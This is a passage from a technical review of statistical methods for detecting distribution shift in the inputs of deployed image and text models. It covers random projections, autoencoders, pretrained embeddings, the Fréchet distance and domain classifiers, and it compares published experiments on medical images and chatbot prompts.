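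A random projection can preserve distances and still reduce a test's power, because it mixes the noise of all D input values into each of its K outputs. If the noise is equal in all directions and the mean shifts in a random one, the projected samples keep only about K/D of the original divergence. Projecting 3,072 pixel values to 32 numbers would keep about 1%. The loss is smaller when most of the noise variance lies in a few directions, as it does in photographs.

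Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, use projections to test for a difference in means. The classical test, Hotelling's T², is a t-test for several variables at once. It weights the difference between the two mean vectors by the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix, which does not exist when the variables outnumber the observations. Their procedure avoids the problem:

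1. Draw a random normal matrix with k rows, independently of the data.
2. Multiply every observation in both samples by it.
3. Compute T² on the k projected variables and compare it with the usual threshold from the F distribution.

For normal data this threshold is exact, because the projected data are also normal and k is smaller than the sample size. A larger k keeps more of the divergence but makes the covariance harder to estimate. In the simplest case, the term that determines power is proportional to √(y(1 − y)), where y = k/n and n is the total number of observations minus 2. This is largest at y = 1/2, so two samples of 100 photographs each would call for 99 projected variables.

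In simulations with 50 observations per sample and 200 variables, the projected test had the highest power of the tests compared, including an MMD test, when the variables were correlated. When they were uncorrelated, a test that uses only each variable's own variance did better. Lopes and colleagues also made 504 comparisons of gene-activity data between groups of patients with the same cancer. At a significance level of 0.01, their test raised false alarms in 0.8% of these comparisons, against 3% for the best rival test for means. They suggest this is partly because random sums of many variables tend to be close to normal even if the variables are not. The test detects only changes in means.

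Its result also depends on the draw of the matrix, so two analysts with the same data may reach different conclusions. *RAPTT* (Srivastava, Li and Ruppert, 2014) averages the p-values from many independent projections. The average needs its own threshold. If 100 p-values were independent, their average would almost never fall below 0.05, and would fall below 0.45 about 5% of the time. The real p-values are dependent because they come from the same data, so the right threshold is lower than 0.45. Srivastava and colleagues find it by simulating normal data with no change, which works because the distribution of the average in that case does not depend on the true mean or covariance. A later version of the Lopes test averages over projections inside the statistic instead.

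For other statistics, a permutation test provides the null distribution. The analyst draws, say, 50 projections before monitoring begins, averages the statistic over them, and recomputes the average for every reshuffle of the pooled samples.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder produces an approximation of the input from the code. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the input and its approximation. After training, the analyst can test for changes in either the codes or the reconstruction errors, which are sensitive to different changes in the inputs.

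For a linear autoencoder trained to compress the red and green values into one number, the best code is the brightness component, up to scale, and the reconstruction error is the square of colour balance. The camera that adds red and removes green leaves the codes unchanged but raises the average error from 2 to 4. A test on the errors would need roughly 65 photographs per sample to detect this, compared with 16 for a test on colour balance, because squaring loses the direction of the shift. A change that brightens both colours affects the codes but not the errors.

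Nonlinear autoencoders follow the same pattern less exactly. A new kind of artefact that the code cannot represent should raise the reconstruction error. A change in the mix of subgroups may not, because the network has already learned to reconstruct each subgroup, so a test on the codes is better for detecting it. A monitor can run both tests, each at half the overall significance level. Both tests may miss changes that affect few pixels, such as a small lesion, because these contribute little to the reconstruction error that training reduces.

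In the kernel tests of Rabanser and colleagues, an untrained encoder did at least as well as a trained one. An untrained encoder has random weights, so it is a kind of random projection with nonlinear steps. These steps can turn a change in the spread of their inputs into a change in the mean of their outputs. For example, if z is normal with mean zero, the average of max(0, z) is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of z, so doubling the standard deviation doubles the average. A convolutional encoder also applies the same small filters across the whole image, which makes it sensitive to local patterns such as edges and texture.

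An untrained encoder needs no training data, so it cannot overfit the reference. But it isn't tuned to the variation that matters in the images. Different random weights also produce a different test, so the analyst has to save the weights and use them for every window.

### How many numbers to keep

The number of PCA components is often chosen by the share of variance they explain, but that share describes only the reference data. In the red and green example, keeping 95% of the variance discarded the one component that changed. Keeping more components lets the test detect changes in more directions, and the alarm rates reported by Badea and colleagues rose with the number of components, but each added direction that hasn't changed adds noise. One compromise is to keep the leading components and add the reconstruction error as one extra number that summarises what the reduction left out.

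The analyst can use the same simulation to choose both the sample size and K, comparing the test's power at several values of K before monitoring starts. The simulation includes at least one injected change that barely affects the leading components.

### Fitting on the cases being tested

The guarantee that a reduction cannot create a shift fails if the analyst fits it on the reference cases and then tests those same cases against new ones. PCA's low-variance directions are those in which these particular cases happen to vary little, and new cases from the same distribution vary more along them.

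Suppose the reference has 100 photographs with 50 independent, normally distributed features, and the analyst whitens all 50 components using those photographs. Whitening sets the variance of the reference photographs to 1 in every component, but the variance of new photographs from the same distribution averages about 2.1. A test sensitive to spread would raise an alarm on almost every window, although nothing has changed. With 2,000 reference photographs the excess variance is only about 3%, but a test with thousands of photographs on each side could still detect it. If the features outnumber the reference photographs, some components have no variance in the reference, and whitening them divides by zero.

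The high-variance components have a milder, opposite problem, because the reference cases vary more along them than new cases do. Autoencoders have a similar problem, because they usually reconstruct their training images better than new ones. Kuncheva and Faithfull fitted PCA on one of the two 50-case windows they compared. This is fair for their purpose, since the distortion affects changed and unchanged windows alike, but a monitor fitted this way that took its threshold from theory would raise false alarms.

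The simplest remedy is to fit the reduction on data that the test never uses, as Rabanser and colleagues did. If there are too few cases for that, the analyst can pool the reference and recent cases and fit the reduction without their sample labels, which keeps a permutation test valid, as it does for the median bandwidth. Pooling also lets PCA pick up a direction that varies only in the recent cases, if the variation is large enough to enter the retained components. However, the components then change with every window, so alarms in March and April may refer to different directions.

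## Using pretrained embeddings for images and text

A pretrained encoder is a network that someone else has already trained, often on millions of photographs or web pages, whereas an autoencoder learns only from the much smaller set of images its owner has collected. The pretrained encoder turns each image or text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the two-sample test compares the embeddings of the reference sample with those of the deployment window. The encoder's weights stay the same from window to window, so no fitting step can distort the comparison, provided the reference inputs were not in the encoder's training data.

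A pretrained embedding can greatly reduce the number of inputs a test needs. Suppose every recent photograph, but no reference photograph, contains a lesion that darkens 100 of its 10,000 pixels by two standard deviations, in a different place each time. The mean of any one pixel then moves by only 0.02 standard deviations, and a test on that pixel needs about 39,000 photographs per sample for 80% power. If the lesion raises one coordinate of the embedding by one standard deviation wherever it appears, a test on that coordinate needs only 16. In text, "The patient denies chest pain" and "no chest pain reported" share only two words, but a good text encoder gives them similar vectors, so a test on embeddings responds more to a change of subject than to a change of wording.

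Like any reduction, an embedding helps a test only by dropping irrelevant variation, and the encoder's training determines what it drops.

### Encoders for medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared encoders on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Five of them had the same architecture and differed only in their training:

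- none (random weights)
- classifying ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs
- the deployed model's own diagnostic task
- self-supervised training on ImageNet, without the labels
- self-supervised training on medical images of the same kind as those in the test

The self-supervised encoders used SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and different images different ones. For each test, Roschewitz and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 32 principal components and ran an MMD permutation test with a Gaussian kernel. They simulated each shift 200 times by changing the mix of patients, scanners or diagnoses in the window.

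When the share of women in one X-ray dataset was lowered from 44% to 25%, neither of the encoders trained with labels detected the change, even with large windows. The self-supervised encoders detected 85% of the sex shifts on average with 250 recent images and all of them with 1,000. Training with labels shapes an encoder's features around the classes, and a patient's sex probably does little to distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs.

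Tests on the deployed model's outputs did even worse on these shifts, detecting fewer than 5%, no better than chance. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, the output test detected 25% of the shifts with 250 exams, while the embedding tests detected at least 80% with every encoder except the random one. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, an untrained encoder did at least as well as a trained one. When the share of patients with the disease changed, however, the output test clearly did best, and the embedding tests detected fewer than half of the shifts on average.

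Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both tests. For a model with C classes, they apply a Bonferroni correction to C + 1 p-values, C from KS tests on the class probabilities and one from the MMD test on the embeddings. With 1,000 recent images, this combination detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift. The correction is stricter than necessary for a model with two classes, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and their KS tests always give the same p-value. The analyst could test one probability and the embeddings at 0.025 each instead of running three tests at 0.017.

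False alarms stayed near 5% except for the output test on mammograms, where they were somewhat more frequent. This may be because each exam contributes four mammograms, which the KS formula treats as independent. The permutation test used by Roschewitz and colleagues kept the four together. They attribute the extra false alarms to chance differences between small samples from a dataset with very unequal classes, but this is less likely because the KS threshold already allows for chance differences.

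The encoder trained on everyday photographs did about as well as those trained on medical images, and sometimes better on mammograms and one of the X-ray datasets. On the retinal photographs, RetFound, a public model trained on a large set of retinal images, had no significant advantage over the other self-supervised encoders. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for judging generated radiology images, argues, however, that CLIP, an encoder trained on natural images and their captions, lacks the knowledge needed to evaluate anatomy and disease. That may well be true of judging whether a generated image is medically right, but detecting that a batch of images has changed is easier because any feature that differs between the batches will do.

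### Changes that an encoder hides

SimCLR trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of an image, which usually differ in cropping, colour and blur. Its embeddings may therefore barely change when a camera's lamp dims or its focus slips. An encoder trained to ignore brightness or noise is good for detecting new kinds of patients but poor for detecting faults in image acquisition. The scanner results above show that some acquisition differences still affect the embeddings, but scanners differ in more than brightness, so those results don't establish that the embeddings would reveal a dimmed lamp.

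Researchers often judge image generators using embeddings from Inception-v3, an image classifier. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) note that Inception-v3 was not trained on extremely altered images, so they find it unsurprising that distances between its embeddings reflect added noise and blur.

A clinic can check its own encoder by running the power simulation described earlier on clean images that have been darkened, blurred or made noisy at several strengths. If the test misses a 20% loss of brightness, the clinic can also test a few simple image measurements. For example, it could test the embeddings at a level of 0.025 and the average brightness, contrast, sharpness, image width and file size at 0.005 each, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

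*TRIG* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that the way software resizes and compresses images changes the features that the Inception encoder extracts. A new version of the resizing library or a change of file format can therefore trigger an alarm.

### Layer, pooling and normalisation

Early layers of a deep network mostly respond to edges and texture, and later ones to objects or meaning. Most studies use the vector just before the network's output, as Roschewitz and colleagues did. An earlier layer may be more sensitive to a sensor fault, because later layers can filter out the fault's effects. A team that wants to detect both sensor faults and changes in patient mix can compare an earlier and a later layer in its power simulation.

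A text model produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and pooling combines them into one vector for the whole text, for example by averaging them (mean pooling). Some models have a special token whose vector represents the whole input. Models that write text from left to right often use the last token's vector, since only that vector depends on the whole text. Mean pooling dilutes local changes. If an application starts adding a five-token phrase to texts of 500 tokens, the phrase contributes about 1% of the average. Last-token pooling may instead respond strongly to a new closing line that has no bearing on the content.

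Many encoders also scale each vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so a test on them compares only directions. This is the right choice when the deployed model uses only the direction. Otherwise, the original length may carry information about the shift, and the team can test it separately.

### Which test to run on embeddings

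Embeddings have enough dimensions to cause the power loss described earlier. With 768 coordinates and 500 cases per sample, Bonferroni-corrected KS tests reject only if D reaches 0.144 in at least one coordinate, which corresponds to a mean shift of 0.36 standard deviations. Reducing the embeddings' dimension first, as Roschewitz and colleagues did, lowers that threshold but may discard the direction that changed.

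Roschewitz and colleagues note that Koch and colleagues had found domain classifiers more sensitive than MMD, but left these classifiers out because someone would have to train a new one for every window. That is a strong objection to training a network on images but a weak one for embeddings, because a logistic regression on a few thousand stored embeddings trains in seconds.

Guan and Zhou's pathology study used such a classifier, along with MMD and two other distances, on images from lymph-node slides. The model under test was PathGen-CLIP, whose own image encoder outputs 512 coordinates. The 33,560 reference images came from three hospitals with the same scanner. The shifted batches came from two hospitals with other scanners, and each had 5,000 images, half tumour and half normal. All four measures separated every shifted batch from the reference. The classifier's AUC was about twice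 its baseline, which would put it close to 1 if the baseline was near chance. Because the batches were so large and the changes so obvious, the study gives little evidence about which measure is the most sensitive.

Its more useful result is that a larger distance did not mean a larger drop in performance. At the first new hospital, the Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the spread of the reference data, was about 130 times its baseline, and the model's AUC for detecting tumours fell by about 0.25. At the second, the distance was about 270 times its baseline, but the AUC rose slightly.

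The way the model classifies explains how this can happen. It compares the embedding z of an image with the embeddings of two sentences, one describing a tumour and one describing normal tissue. The log-odds of a tumour are

α z · (t_tumour − t_normal)

where α is a fixed scale and the t's are the sentence embeddings. Only movement along one direction of the 512 changes the prediction. A new scanner can move the images a long way in the other 511 without affecting the diagnosis, and a smaller shift along the one that counts can ruin it. A two-sample test on the full embedding responds to both.

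### Documents and prompts

The first comparisons for text date from around 2020. *Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings* (Feldhans et al., 2021) compared detectors on film reviews and election tweets with varying amounts of change. The kernel test and a test that directly estimates the difference between the two densities both compare whole vectors, and both did better than KS tests on each coordinate. All the detectors did better with smaller embeddings, as the theory of high-dimensional tests predicts.

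*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) shows that the MMD test can give p-values that are too low when the encoder is not really pretrained. The reference was 15,000 news articles with no sports coverage, and the test windows of 5,000 articles contained from 0% to 100% sport. Over five windows with no sport, the mean p-value should have been about 0.5, since nothing had changed. It was 0.00 with TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a document and how rare it is elsewhere, followed by a dimensionality reduction similar to PCA. It was 0.07 with Doc2Vec, a network that learns document vectors from a collection of texts.

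The false alarms probably arose because both methods were fitted on the same 15,000 articles that served as the reference. Those articles then differ from new ones in the same way that a whitened reference does. The five windows share one reference, so their p-values aren't independent, but a false alarm in every window is hard to attribute to chance. The low p-values at 10% sport are therefore weak evidence that the methods detected the change. A text encoder trained on other documents would avoid the problem.

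Later work mostly uses language models as encoders. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) runs an MMD test on BERT embeddings for a system in production. It repeats the calculation on resampled data to get the median and mean size of the change. *Investigation of Drift Detection for Clinical Text Classification* (2023) reports that both MMD and KS detected changes in patients' drug reviews from a limited number of texts, and it proposes subsampling to make the results more stable.

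Fiddler AI's *The Advantage of Language Model-Based Embeddings* compares encoders on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. The company sells monitoring software and is reporting its own study. Embeddings from large language models were generally more sensitive to changes in the data than older ones. Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, did poorly throughout, and BERT and TF-IDF did well only in some settings. Greater sensitivity is an advantage only at the same false-alarm rate, so a team should first compare the encoders' false-alarm rates on windows of data that haven't changed.

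*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) is the largest recent study, and it examines prompts to chatbots. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The study makes 192 comparisons between prompts a model might learn from and prompts it would later receive, with 1,000 prompts on each side. In some comparisons the second set comes from a later month, and in others it comes from a different group of users or a different place.

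The study's best measure was MAUVE, which groups the embeddings into clusters and compares the share of each sample that falls in each cluster. Scores are close to 0 for very different samples. They averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places, both far from a random baseline. Part of the difference between places may come from a few heavy users with unusual habits, who could dominate the 1,000 prompts from one city because the study sampled prompts rather than users. MAUVE also gives no p-value, so a monitor would need a permutation test that moves all of a user's prompts together.

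Seegmiller and Preum kept only English prompts and only the first message of each conversation, which removes two changes that a deployed chatbot would meet, a new language and longer conversations. Embeddings can miss other changes even when the data contain them:

- **Length.** Encoders read a limited number of tokens, 512 for BERT. If users start to paste long error logs after their questions, everything beyond the limit leaves the embedding unchanged.
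- **Format.** A table and a paragraph with the same content may have similar vectors, although a program that reads the input may fail on one of them.
- **Rare strings.** A new kind of account number changes a few tokens in a long text, and pooling dilutes it.

Simple measurements can detect these changes with little computation. A team might record the number of tokens, the language, the share of characters that are digits or punctuation, and whether the text contains code, then run the single-feature tests on them alongside the embedding test. Seegmiller and Preum point out that such named properties are limited because future prompts may change in ways nobody has thought to name.

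### Fréchet distance

People who evaluate image generators usually compare embeddings with the Fréchet distance instead of MMD. For distributions with means μ_P and μ_Q and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q, the squared distance is

d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With one coordinate, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. On Inception embeddings the measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID.

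The formula equals the true distance only if both sets of embeddings have multivariate normal distributions. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three normality tests to the Inception embeddings of 30,000 photographs, and all three rejected normality with p-values near zero. CLIP embeddings also failed. With that many images, a test would reject even a slight departure from normality, but there is reason to expect a large one because Inception's last layer sorts these vectors into 1,000 classes, so they should form many clusters rather than a single cloud.

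The Fréchet distance formula therefore misses any change that keeps the means and covariances the same. For example, suppose the reference has two coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The points in the window form four clusters centred 1.4 from the origin along the axes, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. The means and covariances match, so the Fréchet distance is zero. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the MMD² is 0.043, about 30 times its chance fluctuation with 500 points per sample. Jayasumana and colleagues show the same effect in a series of such mixtures.

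MMD has this advantage only with a suitable bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 10, the MMD² in the example is thousands of times smaller than its chance fluctuation, so the test also misses the clusters. Jayasumana and colleagues fix the bandwidth at 10 for their measure, which combines MMD with CLIP embeddings, and report that the choice of bandwidth hardly affected the measure's trends. But for vectors of length 1, a Gaussian kernel with that bandwidth ranges only from 0.98 to 1, so their measure is almost exactly a distance between mean vectors.

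The Fréchet distance also needs large samples. Inception embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, so the covariance matrix has about 4 million entries. Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID needed more than 20,000 images to give a stable value, while their measure was consistent on small sets. If every coordinate has variance 1 and nothing has changed, sampling error in the means alone adds about 4.1 to d² with 1,000 images on each side. A permutation test corrects for this, since the reshuffled samples have the same bias, but it has to recompute a matrix square root for each reshuffle. At the 7 seconds per computation that Jayasumana and colleagues measured, 999 reshuffles would take almost two hours. The MMD took 0.07 seconds per computation. Reducing the embeddings to 32 components makes the Fréchet distance quick to compute and fairly stable, but it still misses the four clusters.

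The choice of encoder may matter more than the choice of distance. Jayasumana and colleagues compared images from a full generator with images from the same generator stopped early. Human raters preferred the full version for 92.5% of prompts, and the researchers' own measure also ranked it higher. FID and KID both ranked the early-stopped version higher. KID is an older measure that uses MMD with a polynomial kernel on Inception embeddings. Since KID avoids FID's Gaussian assumption, the Inception embeddings that both use are the likelier cause of the wrong ranking.

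### When the encoder itself changes

Two versions of an encoder can give the same text very different vectors, because training starts from random weights and the meaning of any one coordinate is arbitrary. If the provider updates the encoder while the monitor still uses reference embeddings from the old version, the test compares vectors from two coordinate systems and will probably reject at any reasonable sample size, even if the inputs have not changed.

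If a deployed model takes embeddings as its input, a change in the embeddings is a real change in its inputs. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change. They trained a classifier to label online comments as toxic or safe from a language model's embeddings, then added noise to the test embeddings without retraining it. The classifier's AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is chance. Its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence would not have shown how badly the classifier had failed.

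They describe the noise level at which this happens, 0.02, as about one degree of rotation. This is right if 0.02 is the length of the whole noise vector. But their formula adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates, so the noise vector has a length of about 0.6 and turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. If their code follows the formula, the classifier failed under a large disturbance. They also caution that real updates may behave differently from added noise.

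Sahoo and colleagues conclude that detecting such a failure takes labelled data. Labels are needed to measure the loss of accuracy, but a two-sample test on the embeddings should detect the disturbance without them. Rotating the embeddings by 31 degrees in random directions lowers the average cosine similarity between different comments by about a quarter, which is a large change for an MMD test with a few hundred comments.

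A team can separate a changed encoder from changed inputs with a small fixed set of inputs, perhaps 50 images or texts, that it embeds again with every window. If the new vectors match the stored ones to within rounding error, the encoder and its preparation code are the same as before, and an alarm is about the inputs. If they differ, the team should:

1. Embed the original reference inputs again with the new version.
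2. Refit any reduction, such as PCA, on separate data, and recompute the bandwidth.
3. Repeat the test with both samples in the new version.
4. Rerun the power simulation, since the new encoder may respond to different changes.

This requires keeping the raw reference inputs, not only their embeddings. A hospital that has deleted the images for privacy reasons can't do the first step. If the provider still offers the old version, the hospital can run both versions side by side until it has a new reference, but that reference will include any changes in the inputs since validation.

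## Which combinations have detected which changes

Several groups have each compared combinations of representation and test on a common set of shifts, but their rankings differ. Domain classifiers did poorly in one comparison and best in another. Tests on the deployed model's outputs did best in one and missed half the shifts in another. The rankings differ mostly because the groups simulated different kinds of shift and gave the methods different amounts of data to learn from.

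### Testing the model's outputs

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each dataset has ten classes. They simulated ten kinds of shift in the recent images:

- Gaussian noise, at three strengths
- rotating, moving and enlarging the images, at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes calculated to make the classifier wrong
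- removing images of one class
- removing images of one class and distorting half of the images
- keeping only that class and distorting some of its images

Rabanser and colleagues varied the share of images affected by each kind of shift (10%, 50% or all). They tested from 10 to 10,000 recent images against validation images at a significance level of 0.05, but stopped the MMD tests at 1,000 images because the computation grows with the square of the number of images. One of their representations was the classifier's own output, which consists of ten class probabilities. The table gives detection rates averaged over all the shifts, by number of recent images.

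| Representation | Test | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained encoder | KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Predicted class | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained encoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
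| Principal components | MMD | 38% | 55% | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | not run |

KS tests on the class probabilities did best at every sample size from 20 images up. They also need no extra model, since the deployed classifier already computes the probabilities. But an average over ten shifts depends on which ten. With 1,000 images, the best KS combination and the best MMD combination compare as follows:

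| Shift | KS on class probabilities | MMD on untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: weak, medium, strong | 10%, 23%, 87% | 7%, 30%, 100% |
| Distortion: weak, medium, strong | 70%, 90%, 97% | 63%, 70%, 87% |
| Adversarial changes | 83% | 40% |
| One class removed | 40% | 30% |
| One class removed, half the images distorted | 100% | 87% |
| Only one class left, some images distorted | 100% | 100% |

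Without the adversarial images, which an attacker computes to change the classifier's outputs, the two averages are 69% and 64%, so the gap between them shrinks from nine points to five. Each figure in this table comes from only 30 runs (two datasets, three shares of affected images and five random splits), so a ten-point difference within a row may be due to chance.

The KS formula explains the poor result when one class is removed. If the classifier is nearly always right and confident, removing every image of one class, a tenth of the data, moves the distribution of that class's probability by D = 0.10. Removing half of them gives a D of about 0.05, and removing a tenth gives about 0.01. With ten probabilities, a Bonferroni correction and 1,000 images on each side, the threshold for D is 0.077. The test should therefore detect the complete removal and usually miss the other two, for a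 detection rate of about one in three, compared with the observed 40%.

A chi-squared test on the predicted classes suits this shift better. Its calculated power is about 80% when half of the class is missing. It did badly on average because it ignores changes in confidence that don't change the predicted class.

The class probabilities gave the best results with KS and the worst with MMD at 1,000 images, probably because of their scale. A confident classifier gives most images a probability near 1 for one class, so two images of different classes lie about 1.4 apart, and the median heuristic sets the bandwidth on that scale. If noise lowers the typical top probability from 0.999 to 0.99, each image moves by only about 0.01, which barely changes the kernel values. KS uses only the order of the values, so it detects this drop easily. Logits are probably a better input for MMD, because on their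 scale the same drop is from 6.9 to 4.6.

### Shifts that the outputs do not reflect

An output test can detect only changes that alter the model's predictions. Koch and colleagues ran KS tests on the five class probabilities of their retinal grading model, and compared them with a domain classifier and a deep kernel. In each simulated shift, they filled the window with only one subgroup. When that subgroup was patients with other eye diseases, who made up 10% of the reference, the output test raised an alarm in every run with 100 images each from the reference and the window. The grading model detected 82% of these patients' referable cases, against 58% in patients without other eye diseases, so its probabilities were bound to change. The output test was less powerful for most of the other shifts, and it did not detect a change in the patients' sex.

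Badea and colleagues isolated this weakness with chest X-rays. They used two public classifiers and altered the images in ten ways, such as changing the brightness or contrast, adding blur or noise, rotating the image and covering its centre. Each alteration had three strengths, giving 30 conditions per classifier. They ran one MMD test on 64 whitened principal components of the classifier's internal features and another on five of its logits, with 200 images in each sample.

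The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 cases and the logit test in 52%. With the weakest alterations the rates were 90% and 45%. At a stricter significance level of 0.01, the overall rates were 90% and 42%.

The second experiment changed the features without changing any output. The last layer of each classifier computes its outputs as Wh + b, where h is the list of 1,024 features and W is a matrix of weights. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to the features of every image leaves every output the same. Only 11 of each classifier's 18 outputs are active, so such changes span 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions.

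Badea and colleagues took the direction in which the reference features vary most, kept only the component that does not change the outputs, and added it to the features at three sizes. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The feature test raised an alarm in all six cases (three sizes for each of two classifiers), and the logit test raised none.

The logit result follows from the construction, which made the outputs identical on both sides. The feature result is more informative because the MMD values lay within the range that the ordinary image alterations had produced, so the test was not just detecting an enormous change.

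Ordinary alterations also changed the features mostly in directions that do not affect the outputs. In the median condition, only about 13% of the squared change lay in directions that move the five logits. One component accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the logits, so testing them is close to testing a single number.

The logit test is sometimes more sensitive than the feature test. Badea and colleagues also made the smallest change in the features that would shift all five logits by a chosen amount. On the two original classifiers, the feature test detected five of six such changes and the logit test detected three. On two further networks with different architectures, the logit test detected four of six and the feature test none. On those same networks, the feature test had again detected more of the image alterations (57 of 60, against 36). A small feature change chosen to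 shift the outputs is hard to distinguish from the features' normal variation. As noted earlier, the feature test also missed every change outside its 64 components.

The 97% may not hold elsewhere, because all 30 conditions were software alterations, with no change in the patients, and each affected every image in the window. Detection rates usually fall sharply when only a tenth of the images change. Badea and colleagues also found that alarms from the feature test did not predict how much the accuracy of the predicted probabilities had fallen.

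Their results differ from those of Rabanser and colleagues partly because the distortions differ. Rotating a digit by up to 90 degrees changes what the classifier predicts, while rotating an X-ray by 3 degrees may change only features that the X-ray classifier's last layer does not use.

### Domain classifiers and their training data

In the comparison on digits and small photographs, the domain classifier detected 21% of shifts with 100 recent images and 1% with 10. It is an 18-layer network trained on half of each sample, so with 100 recent images it had 50 of them to learn from. That left 100 held-out cases across both samples, on which it needs about 62% accuracy for the binomial test to have 80% power. With 10,000 images it detected 67% of shifts, close to the rate for the KS tests on raw pixels or random projections.

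Koch and colleagues trained the classifier on far more data, and it did best overall. With 500 training and 500 test images from each side, it detected every shift towards lower image quality or towards patients with other eye diseases. With 30,000 training images from each side and 500 for testing, it detected the sex shift in 79% of runs, but with 1,000 training images it did no better than chance.

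In the sex shift, women made up 60% of the reference and all of the window. If sex were easy to see in a retinal photograph, the best possible classifier would be 70% accurate, and a few dozen test images would be enough to detect the shift. However, human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs. If the classifier's scores are roughly normal, a detection rate of 79% with 500 test images per side corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%. The 30,000 training images were therefore needed to learn a faint signal, and more test images would not have replaced them.

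Koch and colleagues report detection rates by number of test images, which doesn't include the recent images used for training. For patients with other eye diseases, both the domain classifier and the output test detected the shift every time with 100 test images. But the classifier had also been trained on 500 recent images, so it used 600 in total, while the output test used only 100 because the grading model needed no recent images for training. A team comparing methods in a power simulation should give each one the same total number of recent inputs.

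For photographs too poor to interpret, the output test and the classifier each needed about 50 test images per side, and the deep kernel needed about 200.

### Why a deep kernel won one comparison and lost another

Classifier tests did better than deep kernels on the retinal photographs. Koch and colleagues had left classifier tests out of earlier work because Liu and colleagues had found the opposite. The table shows the detection rates for the shift in image quality, with 1,000 training images from each side.

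| Method | Image width in pixels | 100 test images | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 50-layer network | 512 | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier, 18-layer network | 512 | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Classifier, four convolutional layers | 512 | 6% | 13% | 18% |
| Classifier, 50-layer network | 96 | 45% | 66% | 98% |
| Deep kernel, 50-layer network | 96 | 15% | 15% | 42% |

Koch and colleagues shrank the images for the kernel test because its pairwise comparisons took too much memory at full size. This explains part of the gap, since the classifier also lost power on smaller images. But with images of the same size and a network of the same depth, the classifier detected three times as many shifts as the kernel test with 100 test images.

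Koch and colleagues also used a different training objective, maximising the MMD alone instead of the power criterion J that Liu and colleagues recommend. Koch and colleagues had found no benefit from J in earlier work, so the objective is unlikely to account for the whole difference in results.

Network depth had the largest effect on detection. Liu and colleagues used a shallow convolutional network on small images. Koch and colleagues found that a similar network performed so poorly on retinal photographs that they replaced it in their kernel. In the classifier, using the shallow network instead of a deeper one cut the detection rate from 81% to 6%. Results from shallow networks on small images are therefore weak evidence of how well these tests work on large photographs.

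Koch and colleagues suspect that the classifier also benefited from established methods for training image classifiers. They reused the settings of their grading model. A kernel is harder to train, perhaps because each training step produces only one number from two whole batches, while a classifier gets a label for every image.

In one comparison with 500 test images, the kernel test detected all the ethnicity shifts, while the classifier detected 89% on images of the same size. Overall, the retinal results favour trying the classifier first on large images. For small images, or for features already extracted by another network, the earlier results for deep kernels still apply.

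### Changes in the mix of patients

A subgroup shift is easier to detect when the subgroup's share of the inputs changes more and when the subgroup differs more from the other inputs. The change in share is simple to calculate and explains some puzzling results.

Koch and colleagues filled the window with patients of a single ethnicity. Latin American patients made up 69% of their training data and white patients 11%, so a window of only white patients changes the mix by 89 percentage points and a window of only Latin American patients changes it by 31. Even a classifier that identified ethnicity perfectly could tell the window from the training data with only about 65% accuracy for Latin American patients, compared with 94% for white patients. With 100 training images per side, the domain classifier detected the shift to white patients every time. It needed 2,000 to come close to perfect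 detection of the shift to Latin American patients, which the other two methods failed to detect.

Koch and colleagues also tried partial shifts, in which lower-quality images were 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter the window. The classifier lost the least power as the shift became weaker. Even the factor of 5 is a large change. If it applies to the 40% of images with the lowest acceptable quality, it raises their share to about 77%. A clinic where that share goes from 40% to 50% should expect much lower detection rates.

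*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested smaller changes on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The researchers ran MMD tests on three representations:

- 512 features from an autoencoder trained on public X-ray collections
- the 14 outputs of a diagnostic classifier
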